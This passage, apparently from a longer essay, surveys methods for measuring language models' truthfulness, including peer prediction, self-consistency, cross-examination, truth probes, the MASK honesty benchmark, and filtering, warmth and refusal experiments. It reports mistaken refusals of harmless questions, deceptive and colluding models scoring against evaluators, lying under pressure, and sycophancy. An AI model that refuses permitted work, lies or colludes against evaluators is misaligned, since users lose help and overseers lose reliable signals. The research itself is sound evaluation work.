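Another set of experiments compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, using experts of different sizes. Peer prediction got better at distinguishing the two versions as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew, and it worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times larger. Ordinary judge models did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the source, so it gains more from an honest source and is misled more by a deceptive one than a strong expert, which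 can work out the answer alone.

An expert with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest version of Qwen2.5-7B the higher score on 79% of questions. Qwen2.5-3B, a larger expert, did so on only 44%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Detecting deception is also easier than measuring accuracy. Qiu and colleagues compared the average scores of three sizes of Llama with their accuracy in different subjects. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. The negative figure could be due to chance, since there were only three models. But general knowledge is the subject closest to a test of factual accuracy, and these results give little reason to trust the method there.

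Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy against conventional answer keys, including the one for MMLU, the exam in which a manual review found mistakes. They used the keys only to test the method, not as an input to it. This is a reasonable test, but it cannot show that peer prediction would identify a true answer that is marked wrong in the keys.

### Common training text as a kind of collusion

The theorems cover one model lying while the others stay honest, but not collusion, in which several models coordinate their false answers. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Deceptive copies scored worse than honest ones when they were in a minority, but better when they made up at least half of the group. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, though its results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Qiu and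 colleagues leave a reliable defence against collusion to future research.

Peer prediction seems to do more than reward the answer most participants give. To test this, the researchers used models from different families and, in a separate experiment, equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Small experts still did well against larger participants. But the deceptive models deceived because of their instructions or training, which is different from sincerely repeating a mistake.

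Models that have learned the same mistake from the same text can produce much the same pattern of answers as colluding liars. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the target will repeat a common error. A source that repeats the error might raise this to 95% and gain 0.05, while one that gives the true answer might lower it to 60% and lose 0.4. The truthful source could avoid the loss by adding that most people believe otherwise, since this would help the expert predict the target. But a source that gave a false answer with the same remark might score just as well.

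Shared training text is in one respect a harder problem than collusion. Colluding models give answers that differ from their best estimates, and a better scoring rule might remove the incentive to do this. Models that share a mistake because they trained on the same text are already reporting their best estimates, so rewarding honesty would not correct them.

The second theorem requires independent priors, which models trained on largely the same web pages do not have. An evaluator could make the group more varied by adding models trained on text from other countries or periods, or on less filtered text. If only the models trained on filtered text shared an error, the two groups would disagree about it. The evaluator would still need other evidence to decide which group was wrong, because the models trained on less filtered text might share a falsehood that the filter had kept out of the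 others' training text.

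## Consistency and internal signals within one model

An evaluator can compare one model's answers with each other, or examine the model's internal activity while it answers. These methods require no other model and often no answer key.

### Repeating the question

Wei and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by asking it each SimpleQA question many times. Repeated questioning can also help detect made-up claims, because a model that is guessing a stranger's birthday will rarely give the same date twice, while one that has learned the date will usually repeat it.

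In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned this difference into a test. GPT-3 wrote encyclopedia-style articles on 238 subjects, mostly people, and then 20 more versions of each. ChatGPT judged whether each version supported each sentence of the original article. A sentence's score is roughly the share of versions that did not support it. A sentence that only two of the 20 versions support scores 0.9 and is probably made up.

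Human annotators found that 73% of the 1,908 sentences were at least partly inaccurate. Scores based on repetition, averaged over each article, had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words. Checking each article against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article gave a correlation of 0.86. Repetition was therefore a good substitute for a reference text, at least with a model that made up as much as GPT-3 did.

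Researchers still use the method for comparison, for example in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026). *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to individual facts, since one sentence can contain both true and false claims.

### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes a method based on courtroom cross-examination. One model makes a claim, and a second asks it questions, follows up on the answers for a few rounds, and judges the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can play both parts under different instructions. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejected the claim.

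Cross-examination caught more than 70% of false claims across several sets of questions, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of its false claims. When the researchers told ChatGPT to invent false answers, cross-examination caught 87% to 99% of them. These are probably easier to catch because ChatGPT can often answer correctly and does so when questioned.

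Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations by hand. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had answered at least one question wrongly. They suggest that the model may have learned a set of false facts that agree with one another. For example, one model gave the number of vertices of an octahedron as eight. Under questioning, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. These answers are consistent with each other because they describe a cube. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each.

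### Probabilities that obey logic

An evaluator can check a model's probabilities in a similar way. Either a claim or its negation must be true, but not both, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bridge opened before 1900 and a 50% chance that it did not. The total is 120%, so at least one figure must be wrong. Lowering both by ten points improves the average Brier score whether or not the claim is true:

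| | Model's figures (70% and 50%) | Corrected figures (60% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge opened before 1900 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bridge did not open before 1900 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The evaluator can therefore improve the forecast without knowing when the bridge opened. But the improvement is small, and a model that gave 5% to a true claim and 95% to its negation would pass the check despite a very poor Brier score of 0.90.

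Other checks use other rules of logic. For instance, the chance that two events both happen can't be greater than the chance of either one. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tests whether a model accepts what follows from its other answers and whether it treats logically unrelated claims as independent.

Like Regnault's test of thermometers, all of these checks can reveal that there is an error somewhere, but they can't prove that there is none. Consistency can still be useful evidence of accuracy when most of a model's errors are random guesses, as the SelfCheckGPT results show. It is much weaker evidence against a mistake that the model has learned. A model trained on biology textbooks from 1950 might say every time that humans have 48 chromosomes, deny that the number is 46, and correctly work out that 48 chromosomes make 24 pairs.

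### Searching for truth in a model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates true claims from false ones. They reasoned that a model imitating people might write a falsehood even when its activations contain information about the truth.

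Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a set of yes/no questions and writes each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". A program records the model's activations for both versions. It subtracts the average for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no", so that the words themselves don't give the versions away. It then fits a probe, a simple formula that converts a weighted sum of the activations into a number between 0 and 1. The program adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

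loss = (p(claim) − (1 − p(negation)))² + min(p(claim), p(negation))²

The first term penalises the probe when its two numbers don't add up to 1. The second discourages it from always answering 0.5, which would satisfy the first term without distinguishing anything.

| p(claim) | p(negation) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
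| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss but opposite verdicts. Swapping the two probabilities changes neither the first term, which equals (p(claim) + p(negation) − 1)², nor the smaller of the two probabilities. A probe that labels every true claim false and every false claim true therefore has the same loss as a perfect one.

Burns and colleagues scored both readings of the probe against the answer key and reported the better one. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without a key, using claims joined by "and". An evaluator could instead use a few claims nobody doubts, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

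Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another experiment, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. This suggests that the probe was not just predicting what the model would say. But some of the questions were about a supplied text, such as whether a film review was positive, so the results are only partly about factual knowledge.

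### Probes trained on labelled claims

Researchers can also train a probe on claims they have labelled true or false. Such probes often work on claims unlike those in their training. Marks and Tegmark found that theirs generalised well between several sets of statements, according to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe trained on plain text and tested on statements in a chat format. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, was 0.92 for one model and 0.99 for another. Guessing gives 0.5.

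In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained one probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe then distinguished safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's result is promising because anyone can check the training labels without trusting a source. However, a probe trained on arithmetic may not work equally well on history or medicine.

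### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a model's answers rather than its activations. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of true and false labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. It gives each possible set a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

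To measure mutual predictability, a program shows the model all but one of the claims with their labels and records the log probability the model gives to the remaining claim's label. The program repeats this for every claim and adds up the results. The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Labelling every claim "true" would make the labels easy to predict, but it would also label different answers to the same question "true", which counts as a contradiction.

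The program starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or changes one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises the score. It sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, because otherwise the search could get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 70B did as well with these labels as with the correct ones, though the 8B version did somewhat worse. The method also matched correct labels at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, with 80% accuracy compared with 60% for people. It did no better than guessing when the researchers decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, because the model had no information about this preference.

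The TruthfulQA result is impressive, but many writers have corrected the misconceptions in that test, so the model may have learned which claims such writers reject. A mistake that nobody had corrected would probably fit well with the other labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which gives a mathematical defence of this kind of method, measures coherence by the pretrained model's probabilities. It calls the whole process semi-supervised because the search for labels uses no answer key, but the model has already learned from human text during pretraining.

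### Features that a probe can mistake for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work of Burns and colleagues and tested another early probe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* reports that the probes failed on negated versions of the statements, even when the training data included negated statements. A probe that had learned only that "Paris" goes with "France" would fail in this way, because it would accept both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann also pointed out that a probe might detect other properties that tend to accompany truth, such as being widely believed.

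Contrast-Consistent Search is especially open to this objection because its loss is low for any feature that separates a claim from its negation. Suppose the prompt mentions that Alice has an opinion on each question. A probe that gives 1 to whatever Alice believes and 0 to its negation has a loss of zero, even if Alice is always wrong. Farquhar and co-authors showed in 2023 that this happens in practice. Canavan and colleagues describe how the method sometimes detected agreement with a character in the prompt, or the presence of irrelevant words, instead of correctness.

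Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on statements that PolitiFact had rated. Each statement had separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. The only exceptions combined the results of many probes.

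This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use such methods to settle accusations of political bias. An evaluator could mistake the claims that sound left-wing or right-wing for the claims the model represents as true. She might never notice, because these methods are most useful when there is no answer key. But the experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model that may not have encoded whether many of the statements were correct, which would have made political leaning much easier to detect than truth.

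Researchers have tried to repair the methods. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs of statements and adjusts each group's activations separately to reduce the influence of other features. Canavan and colleagues tried this method on some of their data and did not think it changed their conclusions.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe with a perfect AUROC of 1 in a game where the model's instructions contained a secret fact. The probe may just have found a copy of that fact in the activations, so its score does not show that it could detect a truth the model had to work out for itself.

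### Falsehoods learned by association

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling information, not whether that information is true. A model trained on little text about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model trained on many texts that mention Barack Obama and Chicago together may correctly say that he studied there, but may also say that he was born there. Its internal activity could look much the same for both answers about Obama, because both rely on the same learned association.

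To test this, the researchers asked models 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they stopped it from using the person's name at the point of answering and measured how much its predictions changed. They called the falsehood "associated" if the predictions changed by more than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. They then tested how well various signals distinguished each kind of falsehood from correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3 8B:

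| Signal | Unassociated falsehoods | Associated falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the final activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Consistency over five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The signals detected unassociated falsehoods fairly well, but the probability of the answer detected associated ones no better than guessing. Training the model to decline to answer also worked better for unassociated falsehoods. The model declined 82% of new questions of that kind after training on examples of them, but only 33% of new questions involving associated falsehoods after training on examples of those.

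Associated falsehoods made up about 29% of the wrong answers about the people whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, and about 1% for those with the fewest. Internal signals may therefore be least reliable on the subjects people ask about most.

Cheang and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database, as their answer key, so they may have counted some correct answers as false. But the grading allowed for faulty entries, and such cases are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Widely accepted errors that appear in both Wikidata and the model's answers are a bigger concern, because a probe trained on those labels would learn to classify them as true.

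### Replies from defenders of probes

An AUROC of 0.69 is poor but better than guessing, so the activations seem to contain some information about associated falsehoods. Cheang and colleagues tested only two fairly small models on short factual questions. A larger model, or one that reasons before answering, might more clearly distinguish Obama's birthplace from the city where he studied.

Some evidence also suggests that models represent truth separately from popular belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines false claims that people of earlier eras believed. One probe separated these from claims that people of the time would have rejected, using a pattern almost unrelated to the pattern for truth. The model therefore seems to distinguish between "people believed this" and "this is true", as Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to do. But modern text describes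 these old beliefs as mistakes, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the same for a mistake that people still accept. The paper also acknowledges that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

Some philosophers doubt that a model has beliefs for a probe to find. *Are language models rational?* points out that a mind can represent something without believing it, as people do when they imagine. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, replies that it is useful to say a model has a belief if a single number, inferred from its earlier answers and treated as its degree of belief, also predicts its answers to new prompts. Smolin finds that this works well for highly capable models, although it would work for false beliefs too.

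### Scoring honesty and accuracy separately

The MASK benchmark measures honesty without probes by comparing a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure. Ren and colleagues also compare the neutral answers with an answer key to score accuracy separately. They ask each neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief on the matter.

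A question about the number of human chromosomes shows how the two scores differ. The correct answer is 46.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Honest? | Accurate belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | Yes | Yes |
| 46 | 48 | No | Yes |
| 48 | 48 | Yes | No |
| 48 | 46 | No | No |

In the last row, the model gives an answer it believes is false, but the answer happens to be correct. If the answer key wrongly listed 48, every entry in the accuracy column would change, but the honesty column would stay the same.

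Among the models tested in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63%. Many of the most capable models held accurate beliefs in more than 70% of cases, so their lies often contradicted facts they could state correctly when asked neutrally. Evasive answers did not count as lies, so a model could improve its honesty score by avoiding the question.

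Neutral questions may not reveal what a model treats as true. If a developer has trained it to give the same false answer in every situation, MASK will record that answer as the model's belief. A reliable probe might show that the activations still favour the true answer.

### What a perfect probe would tell us

A perfect probe would show which claims a model takes to be true, without being misled by political leaning, popularity or the wording of the question. But the model formed those beliefs mostly from its training text. If all of that text came from 1950, the probe would probably show, correctly, that the model holds the false belief that humans have 48 chromosomes.

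An evaluator could still use the probe to find out where a chatbot's false answer came from. If the probe showed that the model internally represented the correct answer as true, the fault would probably lie in its post-training or instructions. If the model represented the false answer as true, the evaluator would look first at its pretraining text, though post-training can also change what a model represents as true. The probe might also show that a model represented a claim as false when nearly all of its sources accept it. That would be a good reason to investigate the claim, but finding out whether the model or its sources were right would require evidence from outside the model.

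## Controlled comparisons of more and less filtered models

The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to build the same model with and without it and ask both versions the same questions. Researchers have done this with pretraining text, post-training and refusals. They usually grade the answers against a conventional answer key, so the results are a better measure of ordinary knowledge than of whether a less filtered model is right where respected sources are wrong.

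Removing a filter could give a model new knowledge, let it state knowledge it already had, or change only its tone and confidence. Researchers can partly tell these effects apart. A model that lacks a fact will fail however the question is worded, but one that has the fact and doesn't state it may still pick it out of a list. If only tone and confidence have changed, both versions should do about equally well on neutral questions.

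### Filtering for quality and toxicity

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. Several experiments used C4, a large collection of web pages. One program scored each page for quality, according to how closely it resembled Wikipedia, books and a few websites. Another scored it for toxicity, which covers insults, threats and obscenity. The researchers removed pages that scored above or below various cutoffs, and trained a new model on the remaining pages each time. They then trained every model further on question answering and compared it with a model trained on all the pages.

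| Pages removed | Text left | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5 |
| Lowest quality, moderate filter | 73% | +1.2 |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +0.7 |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1 |
| Most toxic, mild filter | 95% | −0.7 |
| Most toxic, strict filter | 61% | −2.7 |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7 |

Two of these filters each left 73% of the text. The one that removed low-quality pages raised the score and the one that removed high-quality pages lowered it, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. Longpre and colleagues suggest that losing text may explain some of the harm from toxicity filters. Another reason may be that toxic text is often high in quality. In the Pile, a second collection, books scored high for quality and higher for toxicity than any other type of source.

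The answer keys came from about 30 public sets of questions, many of which test reading comprehension, so the scores partly reflect how well a model finds an answer in a given passage. Source authority could also affect the scores twice, because the quality filter favours text like Wikipedia and some of the keys rely on Wikipedia. But under the mild quality filter, scores rose by only 1.2 on questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 6.1 on biomedical questions and 6.4 on academic ones. The filtered text's similarity to the keys is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gain. Errors in the keys could still matter. If the filtered model repeated those errors on about 1% of the questions and the unfiltered model answered them correctly, correcting the keys could remove most of the 2.5 difference.

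The researchers also removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing Wikipedia lowered the average score by 0.3, removing books by 2.7, and removing a large general collection of web pages by 4.8. Wikipedia made up only about 2% of the text, and other websites repeat much of what it contains. Excluding a respected source therefore doesn't remove its claims from the training data, or presumably its mistakes.

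### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added offensive text to a clean collection instead of filtering it out. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restrictions. In one comparison, where every model was trained on the same total amount of text, accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the training text, and 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so all of these small models did poorly, and the differences between them are too small to support a strong conclusion. Average scores on eight other benchmarks also barely changed.

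The toxic text had a larger effect on how toxic the models' output was. Before any correction, a model trained with 10% 4chan text had a toxicity score of 49.5 on one test, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text. After the same mild correction, the first model scored 16.3 and the second 36.3. Li and colleagues think the first model had learned to represent toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress.

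A model might likewise learn to recognise popular falsehoods by reading them, but this experiment doesn't test that. Offensive posts are not necessarily false, and MMLU mostly covers academic subjects that 4chan users seldom discuss. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a moderate amount of disreputable text ruins a model's general knowledge.

### Removing a single topic

The clearest evidence that filtering can remove knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on areas of biology relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. According to EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, the training was otherwise identical. The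 filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same amount.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strictest filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered topic, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Filtered topic, each option scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

Subject experts wrote the questions and answers on the filtered topic. Their original test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest option would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The test in the second row of the table never showed the options side by side, which made such tricks harder. The filtered model did no better than guessing on that test.

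The small fall on MMLU may not mean much. MMLU includes some questions on related biology, and a model trained with the same strict filter in the main stage but a milder one in the final stage lost only 0.1 points. The filter seems to have removed knowledge of the topic without much damage to the model's other abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also used post-training to suppress the same knowledge in the unfiltered model. One version then scored 27.4% and 24.4% on the two tests of the filtered topic, lower than the filtered model on the first and equal to it on the second. Some further training soon restored the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered model still lacked it. A low score alone can't show whether a model never learned something or can't express it.

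The filtered models' gaps in knowledge also mattered less when the models were given the relevant text. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they received the abstract along with the question. Filtering pretraining text should therefore affect a model answering from memory more than a chatbot with web search, whose accuracy will depend heavily on the pages it finds.

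In another experiment, the researchers had Claude rewrite scientific documents to contain false biology, then mixed them into the later part of a filtered model's training. The model's scores on the filtered topic often rose, though the researchers had expected them to fall. They suspect that the vocabulary helped the model guess, and that the false claims were not consistent with each other because each document was rewritten separately. If so, scattered falsehoods may do less harm than their number suggests. A model is more likely to learn a mistake that thousands of pages repeat in the same form.

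### Learning which sources to trust

A developer could label where each document came from, rather than remove doubtful text, and let the model learn which sources are reliable. In 2023 Krasheninnikov and co-authors tested whether a model can do this. They invented new names for well-known people and trained a model on statements about which name belonged to whom. One tag marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training text, and another marked statements that contradicted it. When the model later trained on new statements, it relied more on those with the first tag, although nothing else in the new text showed which were correct.

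Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, mixed with a large amount of text that taught nothing useful for the test. The models learned fewer facts from the biographies than they would have without the other text. Adding the name of a website to the start of each useful biography reversed much of this loss, even though the researchers did not indicate which website was worth learning from.

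Both experiments tested invented facts, so the researchers knew the right answers without consulting an authority. The results are encouraging because they suggest a model can learn to favour good sources without a list of approved publishers. But the useless text in the second experiment was not false, so that result is about what a model memorises rather than what it treats as true. In the first experiment, a reliable source was one that agreed with the rest of the training text. A source that corrected a common mistake would therefore look unreliable, as it would with Google's Knowledge-Based Trust.

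### Calibration after post-training

Post-training can change how confident a model sounds without changing the facts it has learned. For example, it worsened GPT-4's calibration. One likely reason is that post-training rewards the answers that raters prefer, which are often the confident ones. Pretraining instead scores every next-word prediction with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that penalizes false confidence.

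Poor calibration worsens a model's Brier score even when its accuracy stays the same. But someone who knows that only 70% of the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are right can correct for this by reading "95%" as "70%", which is called recalibration.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports such a result for Google's Gemma 3 27B. After recalibration, the model's error rate fell steadily as its confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across 14 levels of confidence. This shows that recalibrated confidence can be informative, but not how much calibration was lost in post-training, because the result doesn't compare the model before and after. The recalibration used 1,000 separate trials, and it requires questions with known answers. If the answer key were built from respected sources, those sources would affect the model's confidence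 as well as its score.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) show in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that changing a model's tone can affect its accuracy too. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

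| Test | What it covers | Increase in errors, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation questions from MASK | Conspiracy theories and similar claims | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

On ordinary questions, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London.

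Any extra training might have damaged the models, so the researchers also trained two of them on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which is good evidence that warmth itself caused most of the harm. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a general loss of safeguards probably doesn't explain the effect.

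The warm models seemed to retain most of their knowledge. Four of the five did about as well as their originals on MMLU, while the smallest, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points. Telling two of the models to be warm, without further training, also increased errors, though less consistently. Both results suggest that a warm model often has the right information but fails to give it. But the questions in MMLU differ from those in the other tests, so the researchers can't confirm this for particular answers.

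The scores rely on the benchmarks' own answer keys, and GPT-4o, one of the models tested, marked the replies. The researchers checked its marking against human judgements. Errors in the keys are also unlikely to explain the result, because a model would have to become more accurate as it became warmer, but only on questions where the key repeats an accepted mistake.

The experiment is relevant to chatbots that developers advertise as blunt or uncensored, although warmth is not a filter in the usual sense. If such a chatbot makes fewer errors than a friendly one, it may do so because it is less sycophantic, rather than because it has access to forbidden facts.

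### Truthfulness training and political leaning

Training a model only to prefer true statements may not prevent political bias. In 2024 Fulay and co-authors trained reward models on several collections of true and false statements, including TruthfulQA. They then had the reward models score pairs of political statements on the same topic, one from the left and one from the right. The reward models tended to score the left-wing statement higher, especially on climate, energy and labour unions. The lean was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

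One explanation is that the left-wing statements on some of these topics fit the evidence better, in which case the reward models generalised correctly. The variation between topics is consistent with this. Another is that the people who compiled the true statements relied on sources that lean left. One side's statements may also be closer in style to the careful answers in a set of facts. The models may also have learned during pretraining to associate left-wing views with reliable writers, and the truthfulness training may only have strengthened that association.

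These explanations have different implications for anyone worried about source authority, and the scores can't show which is right. One useful test would be to train a reward model only on statements about arithmetic, as Canavan and colleagues did with a probe. If that model still leaned left, the sources behind the sets of facts could not be the reason. The experiment also can't show whether truthfulness training made the models more or less accurate about politics, because the political statements were largely opinions, which have no correct answers.

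### Refusals and knowledge

Models do sometimes refuse questions they could answer. A model that declines to explain how to blow up a balloon because the question contains "blow up" almost certainly knows the answer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied these mistaken refusals by training base models on ordinary instructions and a few hundred examples of how to respond to harmful requests. In one version, the examples contained a standard refusal followed by an explanation of the danger, and in another, only the explanation.

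The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with refusals answered 40% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while the explanation-only version answered 65%. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 52% and 76%. None of these versions complied with more than 6% of the harmful requests in either of two tests. The change in training therefore produced many more useful answers with little loss of safety.

Average scores on six standard benchmarks differed little between versions of the same model, ranging from 53.3% to 54.1% for three versions of Llama and from 46.2% to 47.7% for three versions of Mistral. The differences on MMLU alone were larger but inconsistent. The explanation-only version scored lowest among the Llama models, about six points below the version with both parts, but highest among the Mistral models. These differences seem more likely to be due to chance than to any general effect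 of refusals on knowledge.

This result is weaker evidence than it may appear. Models rarely refuse questions about school subjects, so a change in how often they refuse could hardly affect their scores on those questions. The experiment also didn't include a version trained without any safety examples.

Models can also refuse because they don't know. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three small models from different developers that were almost equally accurate, at 30% to 32%. On questions about events after their training, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions it did not get right, while Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third. Llama had probably not kept secret a mass of knowledge that Qwen was free to share, since neither model could have read about the events. It was just more willing to abstain. (Another copy of Qwen3-1.7B marked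 the answers, so small differences in accuracy mean little.)

### When truthfulness and refusals interfere

Truthfulness and refusals may still be connected inside a model. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) adjusted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model towards truthful answers. They measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA and how often it complied with harmful requests from a safety test.

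| Strength of adjustment | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

The researchers traced the trade-off to parts of the model that seem to affect both refusals and false answers. They conclude that safety training may unintentionally suppress factual knowledge. This is possible, but in the experiment in the table, they changed truthfulness and observed the effect on refusals. To support the conclusion directly, they would need to train a model to refuse and show that this made it less accurate on questions it still answered. They also developed the adjustment with other TruthfulQA questions, so the gain may not extend to different kinds of facts.

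An example from Mahmoud and colleagues shows that a reply is not necessarily more accurate than a refusal. The ordinary model declined a question about race and crime. The other reply, which they present as the truthful one, gave crime rates for six groups and attributed them to the FBI. All six figures end in either 44.6 or 44.9. Real statistics would be very unlikely to follow this pattern, so the model probably made the figures up. A reader who saw the refusal as censorship might have believed these figures were the suppressed truth.

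### More optimistic but no more accurate

Many people download open models that have been modified to stop refusing requests, a change that is supposed to leave everything else the same. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this by comparing two models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, with a modified version of each. Each of the four versions played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Every version made each prediction five times from the same information, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Later market prices determined which predictions were correct, so the scoring did not rely on anyone's authority.

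| Change in the modified version | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.8 points | +10.9 points |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words | 3.7 to 2.7 | 3.5 to 1.3 |

The modified versions of Qwen and Gemma were both more optimistic than the originals, and both used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence rose in Qwen but fell slightly in Gemma. No version showed any skill at prediction. The original versions had never refused the task, so the modification could not have revealed forecasts that refusals had hidden.

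A more optimistic model can look more accurate when the market is rising. Warsaw's main index rose in 12 of the 18 weeks, so someone with no knowledge of the market could have been right two-thirds of the time by always predicting a rise. Among the largest companies, the modified Gemma's bets gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost an average of 0.61% when it fell, while the original's averaged close to zero in both. If the market had risen every week, a careless tester might have concluded that removing refusals made the model a better forecaster.

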